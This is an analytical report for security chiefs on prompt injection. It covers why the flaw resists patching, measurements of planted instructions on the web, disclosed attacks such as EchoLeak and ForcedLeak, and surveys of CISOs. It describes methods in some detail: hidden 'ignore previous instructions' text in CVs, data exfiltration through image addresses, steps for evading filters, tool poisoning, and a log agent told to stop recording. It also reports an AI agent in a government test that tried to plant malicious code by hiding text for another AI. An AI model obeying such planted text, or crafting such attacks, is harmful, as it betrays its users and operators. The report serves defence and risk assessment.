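# Prompt injection as a continuing risk for chief information security officers

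## What is prompt injection, and why can it not simply be patched?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a job application, and the model follows them against the wishes of the person using the software or the company running it. The instructions can be written in ordinary English, so the attacker doesn't need malicious code.

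In most companies, prompt injection is the responsibility of the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who oversees who can access which systems and data, how these are defended, and which risks the business knowingly accepts, including for AI systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. Prompt injection doesn't fit those frameworks well, because CISOs routinely fix software flaws by installing the vendor's patch, and no vendor has a complete patch for this one.

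### How outside text becomes an instruction

A language model continues a piece of text called the prompt. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes part of the prompt and leaves room for text from elsewhere. A translation service, for example, can be little more than a line asking for a translation into French, with the customer's text pasted underneath. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which that text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a joke. OpenAI's model GPT-3 output the joke, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks.

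A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the weakness "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and pointed out that people were already building products by joining strings of text in this way. Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection", according to Wikipedia, but Willison's term stuck. The same week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

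Those attackers used direct prompt injection, typing their instructions straight into the product. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the product and instead leaves text where the system will pick it up while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the assistant open beside the page. They also described attackers planting text in emails that an assistant would process or in public code that a programming assistant would draw on, and they predicted injections that copy themselves into a system's memory and outlast the session. While direct attackers mostly manipulate their own conversations, indirect attackers manipulate someone else's, with that person's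 data and permissions.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak is a user talking a model out of its own rules, for instance by inventing a scenario in which the model has no restrictions. Willison's definitions, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, count an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The confusion causes practical problems. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two catalogues that security teams consult, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, and that vendors sell "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean.

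### The job applicant's hidden line

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 by David C, its technical director for platforms research. A recruiter's software sends a model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One candidate has added a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A person reading the CV would not see the white text, but the software extracts it with the rest, so the model receives a single prompt containing instructions from both the recruiter and the candidate. If the model follows the candidate's instruction, the candidate gets an interview without ever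 having had an account on the recruiter's system.

Applicants do try this, though few hide an actual instruction. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes running a detector over 196,682 résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ. The detector flagged 2,030 for hidden text, about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only keywords, such as lists of skills. The reported proportions imply that roughly 140 résumés contained an instruction, or about seven in every ten thousand. Hidden keywords also appear in résumés from 2019, when the likely target was older keyword-matching software. The study did not test whether any of the hidden text worked.

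An experiment suggests that injected text can work without containing a command. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional sentences to résumés without adding any qualifications. The sentences reliably raised an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few résumés contained such additions. When the candidates differed more in quality, the effect was weaker on average but occasionally put a worse applicant above a better one.

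The CV screener produces only a score, but an agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output causes actions such as sending email or running code. The model writes which tool to use and with what inputs, and the surrounding software runs it, so an attacker who can change the model's output can change what the company's systems do. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, without any employee having to click on anything.

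### The comparison with SQL injection

Security professionals who first encounter prompt injection tend to liken it to SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection has been a standard way of breaking into websites for nearly thirty years. The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now calls the comparison dangerous because of how programmers fixed SQL injection.

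Willison's post has a compact example. A website looks up a user by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever the visitor typed as a username:

`select * from users where username = '...'`

A visitor types a quotation mark into the username box, which closes the username early, and then a command to delete the table of users. The database receives one string, finds a valid command in it and runs it. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the query with a question mark where the username belongs and passes the username separately, so the database treats it as a value whatever it contains. If a visitor types a command, the database looks for a user with that name and finds nobody. This protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so it also covers inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

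Willison hoped language models could likewise have one slot for the instruction and others for data. OpenAI already offered a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections placed in the input field still worked. By April 2023 he had concluded that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

David C explains why prompt injection cannot simply be patched. A database executes instructions separately from storing or comparing data, and a parameterised query assigns each piece of text to one of those uses. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. It follows the developer's instructions because compliance is a likely continuation of the text, and it can follow a stranger's for the same reason. Putting instructions and data in separate fields on a form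 makes no difference if their contents end up in one sequence. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, or mark the data as data. In his view, each of these tries to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. They make a successful attack less likely, but they do not rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out injection into a database.

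### Do the labels inside a prompt count as a boundary?

Current chat models use special markers to separate the developer's instructions from the user's messages and from text that a tool has fetched, and developers train models to give fetched text no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how these labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then labelled every word of a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as coming from the user. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability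 of being user text. The style outweighed the label, and attackers control the style of the text they write. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion of this kind to 70% where they measured the most.

A better-trained model might attend to its labels more closely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit on how far that can go. Suppose a mechanism inside the model has to judge from the internal representation of some text whether the text is trusted, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

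½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same representations and 0 if they produce them equally often. Any overlap leaves some error. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because a word such as "should" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers the proof assumes overlap, and measurements on one small model are consistent with that. The second half of the argument concerns training, which covers a finite number of phrasings while an attacker can reword without end. It follows that no defence working only inside the shared representation can guarantee that a model's security decisions stay the same when someone rewords or disguises the same content.

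The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and the two small models that Pant and colleagues tested refused all five injections. The property they prove unattainable is also weaker than what a CISO would want, because a model that consistently obeyed every planted order, however disguised, would satisfy it. Filters placed around a model face a similar limit. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a filter cannot make every output safe if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves harmless prompts alone. The proof does not cover filters that can reject a prompt outright, but those filters sometimes block legitimate work.

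Both results concern particular designs. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate channels, and systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool may run. So the claim that nobody can patch prompt injection applies to models as companies now build and deploy them. Even a clean separation would probably leave part of the problem, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues, because false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions. The hidden keywords in those résumés are an everyday example of such data.

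### The confused deputy

David C proposes the "confused deputy" as a better comparison for prompt injection than SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person misusing it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

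Hardy described the compiler as serving two masters. It wrote statistics on the company's authority and debugging output on the user's, but it could not specify which authority applied to which file. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable references that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user has one for the billing records.

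MITRE's *CWE-441*, the entry for confused deputies in a standard list of software weaknesses, notes that SQL injection could also be described this way, so the Centre's distinction between prompt injection and SQL injection depends on the word "inherently". Hardy's colleagues could find the lines of code that wrote the statistics and the debugging output and tie each to its proper authority, but a language model contains no such lines. The recruiter's words and the applicant's words both feed into every prediction, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to assume the worst. Once a model can call a tool, the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

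The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle procurement, with broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show what looks like normal activity by a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

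### A risk to manage, and a history that could repeat

David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Organisations can make attacks less likely and less damaging, but some risk will remain, and a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate it. He puts more weight on deterministic controls, which are limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs, than on keeping hostile text away from the model. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can always find another wording, and he tells buyers to beware of vendors who claim their product can "stop" the attack. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. The Centre has kept to this position, advising firms in August 2026 not to rely solely on the safeguards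 built into a model or an agent framework, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported.

His warning draws on the history of SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Safer defaults spread and the attack became rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection.

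The parallel with SQL injection may even be too optimistic. Those attacks declined because programmers eventually adopted a complete fix, and no such fix exists for prompt injection. Pant and colleagues offer the buffer overflow as a different precedent. This flaw lets an attacker's data run as code in a computer's memory. Engineers took about three decades to contain it with a combination of partial measures, several of which attackers learned to get around one at a time.

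## How often are real organisations attacked through prompt injection?

David C expects a wave of breaches, and some published figures make it sound as though it has already begun. Many of those figures combine four things: hostile text on web pages, researchers' demonstrations against products, real attackers' attempts against systems in use, and losses that victims have confirmed. Text on a page can do harm only if an AI system reads it, follows it and has access to something worth stealing or breaking. Google's researchers searched public web pages for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. They did not examine any agents, but AI News (2026) reported that such pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents.

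### Planted text on the public web

Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. They looked for familiar prompt injection phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, then used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most early hits were false alarms, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it.

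Much of what remained was harmless or self-interested. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, some wanted extra context in summaries, and some promoted their own business over others. Others tried to keep AI systems away, including one who sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained instructions to hand over data, and several contained instructions to delete the files on the user's machine. These looked like experiments or pranks by individuals, and the researchers saw no significant use of the better data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

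The most widely quoted figure from this work is a 32% rise in malicious detections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Snapshots from two months are also weak evidence of a trend. Google does expect the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers are using AI to cut their costs.

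In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted prompt injections on the public web. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, and added a few thousand results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched this data for 3,963 phrases and found 31,206 matches. Manual review confirmed that 15,387 of these were real instructions to an AI system, on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from Common Crawl, or about eight for every million addresses processed.

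Most of the instructions were part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their content, and the site's own operator had written about 80% of them. One instance could have several aims. The largest group, 8,469 instances, was meant to make AI systems reading the page produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. In 4,093 instances, the text told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Attempts to improve somebody's reputation accounted for 1,521 instances, including 48 that promoted a job candidate. Destructive commands appeared in 157 instances. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

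A company whose agent reads the open web is therefore more likely to run into sabotage meant for scrapers than to be specifically targeted by an attacker. Much of the injected text is also fairly old. Khodayari and colleagues found 8,620 archived copies of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, and 5,672 of them already contained an injection.

Both searches started from known phrases, though, and such searches mostly find crude attempts. Neither would have found the self-promotional sentences that Baxi and colleagues added to résumés, because those sentences contained no instruction to ignore anything. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound, and note that it may also miss disguised text and text in languages other than English.

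### How often models obeyed it

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the planted text works by drawing 100 different examples and asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model saw each page in four formats (plain text, HTML code, the server's full response, and a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it), which made 5,200 trials. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model followed the planted instruction instead of the request for a summary.

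| Models | Trials | Followed the planted instruction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 | 4.2% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 | 1.2% |
| Closed | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |

The study's headline success rate of 8% (about 24 of 300 trials) applies only to small models reading plain text. Plain text was also the riskiest format across all models, at 3.9%. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was invisible to human readers, so the passage looks like any other paragraph. The full server response had the lowest success rate, 0.2%, partly because a quarter of those trials ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

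The two halves of the study can be combined to give a very rough estimate of the background risk. If about eight pages in a million contain an injection, and a closed model follows about 0.6% of those it meets, then an agent reading pages at random would follow one about once in 20 million pages, and usually the result would be some silly output. This estimate is little help in judging the risk of a deliberate attack, because someone who emails a company's assistant has chosen the target and can test the wording beforehand. The models in the trials could also only summarise, so the results don't show what an agent with access to email or payments would have done.

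### Text written for a particular target

Security firms that hunt for malicious pages find more ambitious examples than a broad scan does. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases and 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the injected text. One site contained instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another had instructions to buy a pair of running shoes. A page imitating a betting company's website included instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source.

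The most developed case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it, and only one had to succeed. Some of the text was too small to see or matched the background colour, some appeared only after a quick scan would have finished, and some repeated the instruction in several languages. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had got past an ad checker in use.

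Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but its evidence is about their aims. It grades each case by the instructions in the text, because defenders seldom see which attempts succeed. A hidden line on a small website telling AI systems to delete their database therefore counts as critical, even if no system with a database reads it. The company also reports that 14.2% of the attempts in its data aimed to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation, but it doesn't give the total. Its sample clearly differs from the academic one, since visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible cases among their 15,387.

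Forcepoint, another security company, published findings in the same week as Google. They included a complete set of PayPal instructions for agents that can make payments and a donation link planted in a page's metadata, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42 had described a very similar donation link a month earlier, so the two firms may have found the same page. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that the people who planted them share tools.

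### Hostile instructions in software for agents

Developers also give agents ready-made components, and these can contain instructions too. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, along with their descriptions, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Tool poisoning means putting hostile instructions in what the agent reads about a tool. An agent skill is a package of written guidance for a task. Because a skill consists of instructions, a scanner needs a rule for deciding which instructions are attacks. Snyk, a software security company, looks for hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose.

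Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% ran code when installed or imported, a standard technique in ordinary malware. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, none ran code when installed or imported, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. Ox's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, said the approach appeals to attackers because the agent already has the permissions and they only have to convince it to use them.

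These percentages are shares of the components that Ox had already flagged, not of all skills. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills, found about 25,000 suspicious and judged more than 3,000, or about one in 300, directly malicious. If Ox's 26% held for ESET's malicious skills, about one in 1,150 of all the skills analysed would contain a prompt injection. If it held for the suspicious ones, the figure would be nearer one in 140. The companies used different samples and definitions, so even this wide range is only a guide. A malicious skill in a public marketplace also affects an organisation only if somebody there installs it.

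### EchoLeak and other demonstrations

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. The attacker sends an employee a normal-looking email that contains instructions, and the employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine company documents and adds them to the context window, the text the model can use to produce its answer. The instructions tell the model to take sensitive material from that window and add it to the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to display the image, it requests that address, which sends the data to the attacker.

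Microsoft had defences along this path, but the researchers got past each one. To avoid a classifier that screened for injections, they addressed the email's instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that could be made to pass the request on. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected, so EchoLeak is a proven weakness in a widely used product rather than a known breach. François Deruty, chief operating officer of the security company Sekoia, told the French technology site Clubic in October 2026 that defences had since adapted but the principle still held.

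ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce assistant, worked in much the same way. An attacker could put instructions in a company's public contact form, and the submission became a customer record. When an employee asked the assistant to process the new lead, it queried other records and sent them out through an image address on a domain that Salesforce still trusted. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) calls this a "real incident", along with two others, but names no victim for any of the three. The others are DockerDash, in which the poisoned description of a software image took over Docker's assistant, and ContextCrush, which used a poisoned library of programming documentation.

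Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). The first attack shows how loosely people use the term prompt injection. Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click, and another extension could forge one with six lines of code. Because the forged click selects a task that Anthropic wrote, the attack doesn't require the assistant to treat outside text as an instruction. The flaw is a missing check in ordinary software, and a vendor can add that check. The Hacker News (2026) found the flaw still open on 14 July, although in the default mode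 the user still has to approve the task. The other disclosures concerned ChatGPT's connections to outside services, poisoned memory and browser extensions, according to a summary by Adversa AI.

Demonstrations the following month fit the definition properly. CTech reported that the Israeli company Zenity showed that a single malicious email could make Claude in Chrome extract a user's Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise accounts such as Slack. A calendar invitation had similar effects through Comet, Perplexity's browser, and reached the user's password manager. According to Notebookcheck, the Claude user had only asked for a summary of the inbox, and the attack worked even in the mode where the assistant asks before acting.

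Demonstrations like these are good evidence of what an attacker could do to a product on the day of the test, but not of how often attackers do it, because the researchers chose the target, wrote the email and supplied the victim's account.

### Attacks on systems in use

Accounts of attacks on live systems are fewer and much less detailed. Adrien Merveille, technical director of Check Point in France, told Clubic about a company that used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of an attack. Attackers hid instructions in the headers of web requests, some of which accept free text. They told the agent to stop recording activity from a certain IP address for ten minutes. The agent complied, and once the attackers had finished, they sent a last hidden message telling it to return to normal.

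The story is plausible, since logs contain text that strangers wrote, but it is one vendor's anecdote. Merveille didn't name the company or the attackers, or explain what the attackers did in those ten minutes. The attack also requires an agent that can change what the system records, which is an unusual permission for software meant to read logs.

Two other cases have a named target. Help Net Security recounts that an attacker got a change accepted into the public code of Amazon Q, a programming assistant. The change ordered the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Because the attacker had to tamper with the product itself, the case is as much a compromise of Amazon's software supply chain as a prompt injection. In the other case, an AI agent with internet access tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute,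 a government body. The agent identified an AI assistant that helped to run the project and wrote text that the assistant could read but humans could not see, according to LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026). The institute says that no harm resulted.

Less serious misuse seems to be more common. Gilles Walbrou of the bot-detection company DataDome told Clubic that people had got customer-service chatbots to write code for them, which uses some of the operator's computing time and may embarrass it.

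### The Binance theft

The largest recent theft involving a company's own AI tool was from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $6.3 billion at the end of October 2026. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial report, which describes a campaign of several months. In June an engineer installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance replaced the machine, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices. One of those devices had permission to deploy software, and nine days later the attackers used it to run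 the script that began the theft.

The Binance theft shouldn't be counted as a prompt injection loss unless Binance says that the attackers injected instructions into its internal AI tool. They might have, but Binance hasn't said so. They already controlled an employee's computer, and may simply have used the tool as that employee could. Neither The Block nor The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) mentions prompt injection, although the latter quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, regards the use of the victim's own AI tool as the new element in the attack. The other parts of the attack, including the fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, needed no language model.

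The case still matters to a CISO deciding what an internal agent may access. An agent that can act on many employees' machines is useful to anyone who gains control of it, whether through prompt injection or a stolen laptop.

### Where nobody is counting

None of the web or software measurements track whether attacks lead to losses, so they aren't evidence that losses are rare. They also cover the places that are easiest to search. Common Crawl skips most social media and pages behind a login. It contains no private email, where EchoLeak would have arrived, and no customer records, where ForcedLeak hid its instructions. It also lacks the shared drives, support tickets, calendars and chat channels that a company's own assistant reads all day. A security vendor may see some of this traffic on its customers' networks, but the shares that Unit 42 publishes without totals can't be used to calculate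 how often attacks occur.

Incidents inside companies are even harder to count. A victim may not disclose an attack, or may disclose the theft without explaining how the attacker got in. Surveys of security chiefs about breaches depend on what the chiefs know and are willing to report, and some victims won't know they were attacked. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, the logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work. In Merveille's story, the agent had stopped recording the activity an investigator would look for.

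## What do security chiefs report, and how far can the surveys be trusted?

Victims rarely publish details, so most public figures about AI security inside companies come from surveys of the people responsible for it. Most sponsors sell security products or advice, and few asked about prompt injection by name. The surveys are fairly good evidence of what security leaders worry about and what they think they can control, but much weaker evidence of how often attacks happen.

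### How worried are security leaders?

The technical publisher O'Reilly polled 209 security professionals in September 2026, and 11% were worried about prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). Cognizant, an IT services company, polled 201 senior security leaders in the United States for *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), and 38% called it a top concern. The figure was 58% in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) by NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents and surveyed about 160 security and data leaders in August and September 2025.

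Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NeuralTrust asked "Which AI agent risks worry you the most?" and reported shares for six risks. The shares add up to 303%, so the average respondent chose about three. A random choice of three from the six would include prompt injection half the time, which makes the 58% who chose it less striking. O'Reilly's poll also covered everyday problems, such as data leaking through commercial AI tools and staff trusting unchecked output, each of which worried 49% of respondents.

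Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks 11% is too low and cites research in which about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text aimed at AI. If he means the study by Zhang and colleagues, it is weak support, because most of the hidden text was only keywords.

Other surveys cover prompt injection only indirectly. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey that closed in June and covered 306 security executives in six countries, has no figure for it. Respondents most often named AI-powered phishing (61%), malicious AI agents (49%) and deepfakes that get past identity checks (45%), and 81% were concerned about AI systems having excessive access. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a poll of more than 300 security professionals that he ran with Sounil Yu. Those respondents worried most about the credentials that agents use and about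 "runtime AI data", meaning the prompts, retrieved content and memory an agent works from. Indirect prompt injection arrives through that data, so some respondents may have had it in mind without using the term.

The best sign that concern is growing is Proofpoint's survey of 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI and Human Risk Reshape CISO Priorities in 2026* (2026), 78% considered generative AI a security risk, up from 60% in 2025. Evanta (2026), which runs communities for executives, provides weaker evidence because it had only just added "Enabling and Protecting AI" to its list of options when its CISOs ranked it their top priority.

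### Which controls do companies have?

Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) has the most detail on controls. The research firm Cybersecurity Insiders ran the survey in early 2026 with support from Check Point, a security vendor. The 1,042 respondents were security and IT staff, ranging from network engineers to CISOs. Only 17% said their organisation had broadly deployed runtime controls, which check a model's inputs and outputs while it is in use. More than half (56%) had no formal process for testing the security of their generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc.

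Many companies already have a web application firewall, which filters traffic to their websites, but only 22% of respondents rated theirs effective at detecting attacks such as prompt injection. When Cybersecurity Insiders asked whether security tools could stop malicious prompts in real time, 13% said yes, 26% said the tools could only raise an alert, and 49% said they could do neither. Even the 13% may overstate protection, because the question was about prompts "sent to AI services". A tool that screens what employees type could still miss an instruction in an email that the assistant fetches by itself, as in EchoLeak.

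Two surveys asked specifically about prompt injection controls. NeuralTrust found that 27% of respondents had a filter for it. In *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), a slide deck from the consulting firm BCG, 16% had detection in use and another 27% were piloting it. BCG presents its findings as the views of about 300 cybersecurity leaders, but only 70 answered the question on controls, so 16% is about 11 people. BCG also found that companies with more controls were less likely to report serious harm from AI threats, but that finding compares just 18 respondents with 26 others.

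NeuralTrust's adoption figures conflict. According to its summary, 72% of organisations have implemented or are scaling agents. In the survey itself, only 14% had agents in production or were scaling them across departments, while 40% were running pilots and 46% had not started. Although 29% claimed comprehensive security controls for agents, at least half of those organisations had no agents in production on which to test them.

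Respondents also differ in what they count as a control. Zeltser found that organisations most often secure AI with general-purpose tools they already own, and least often with products made for AI security. One respondent may count an existing data-leak scanner as protection for an agent while another does not. Written policies are a poor substitute for either kind of tool, since 45% of Check Point's respondents had documented AI security policies but only 14% enforced and audited them.

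### What counts as an incident?

The share of companies reporting an AI incident ranges from about 20% to 95% across surveys. The highest figure comes from the security vendor Trellix's survey of 600 CISOs, summarised in Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) gives a figure in the middle of the range. Zenity, the company behind the demonstrations against Claude in Chrome and Comet, commissioned that survey.

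| Survey | Date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix | Published October 2026 | An insider incident with a link to an agent or other autonomous system, in the past 12 months | 95% |
| Cognizant | Published October 2026 | An AI-related security incident, in the past 24 months | 83% |
| Check Point | Early 2026 | A confirmed security incident related to generative AI, at any time | 54% |
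| Cloud Security Alliance | Published April 2026 | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| NeuralTrust | August–September 2025 | A security incident related to AI agents | 19.5% |

These figures measure different things. Trellix counted any link between an autonomous system and an insider incident, however minor. When it asked who or what had caused the incidents, respondents attributed 28% on average to AI or autonomous systems, and the rest to careless or malicious people. In Check Point's survey, the most common type of incident was discovering that employees were using AI tools without approval (41%), followed by attacks that used AI-generated content, such as phishing emails (37%), and leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services (32%). A company could report any of these without having experienced a prompt injection. Only 8% of respondents described their worst incident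 as severe.

Cognizant is the only sponsor to publish a rate for prompt injection across a whole sample, but the rate cannot be right, because it reports that 93% of security leaders had experienced prompt injection and only 83% had experienced any AI-related incident. The 93% may be the share with any AI incident among respondents who named prompt injection as a top concern. Either way, the figure is not a reliable measure of attacks.

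Companies that look harder for incidents may also find more of them. Cognizant reports an incident rate of 93% at organisations whose CISO leads security, and attributes this to better detection. But the rate was only 71% at companies with complete visibility of their AI systems and 67% at those that detect incidents within a day, which Cognizant attributes to better security. Either explanation could be true, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between them.

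NeuralTrust's "one in five" has a different weakness, which is its size. Of 164 respondents, 19.5% is 32. If the 164 were a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. That comes to about six percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 26%. NeuralTrust adds that 68% of incidents involved prompt injection. If this refers to the 32 organisations, it means about 22 of them, with a margin of 16 points. The chart gives 164 as the base, which would mean 112 organisations with a prompt injection incident when only 32 had an incident of any kind.

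The margin-of-error formula covers only random sampling error. It ignores the possibility that people who answer a questionnaire about agent security may have more agents, more worries or more incidents than their peers. Check Point's report claims a margin of three points, which would be correct for 1,042 randomly chosen people, but its respondents came from Cybersecurity Insiders' community of more than 600,000 professionals. The firm balanced them by role and industry, but those who chose to respond may still be unrepresentative.

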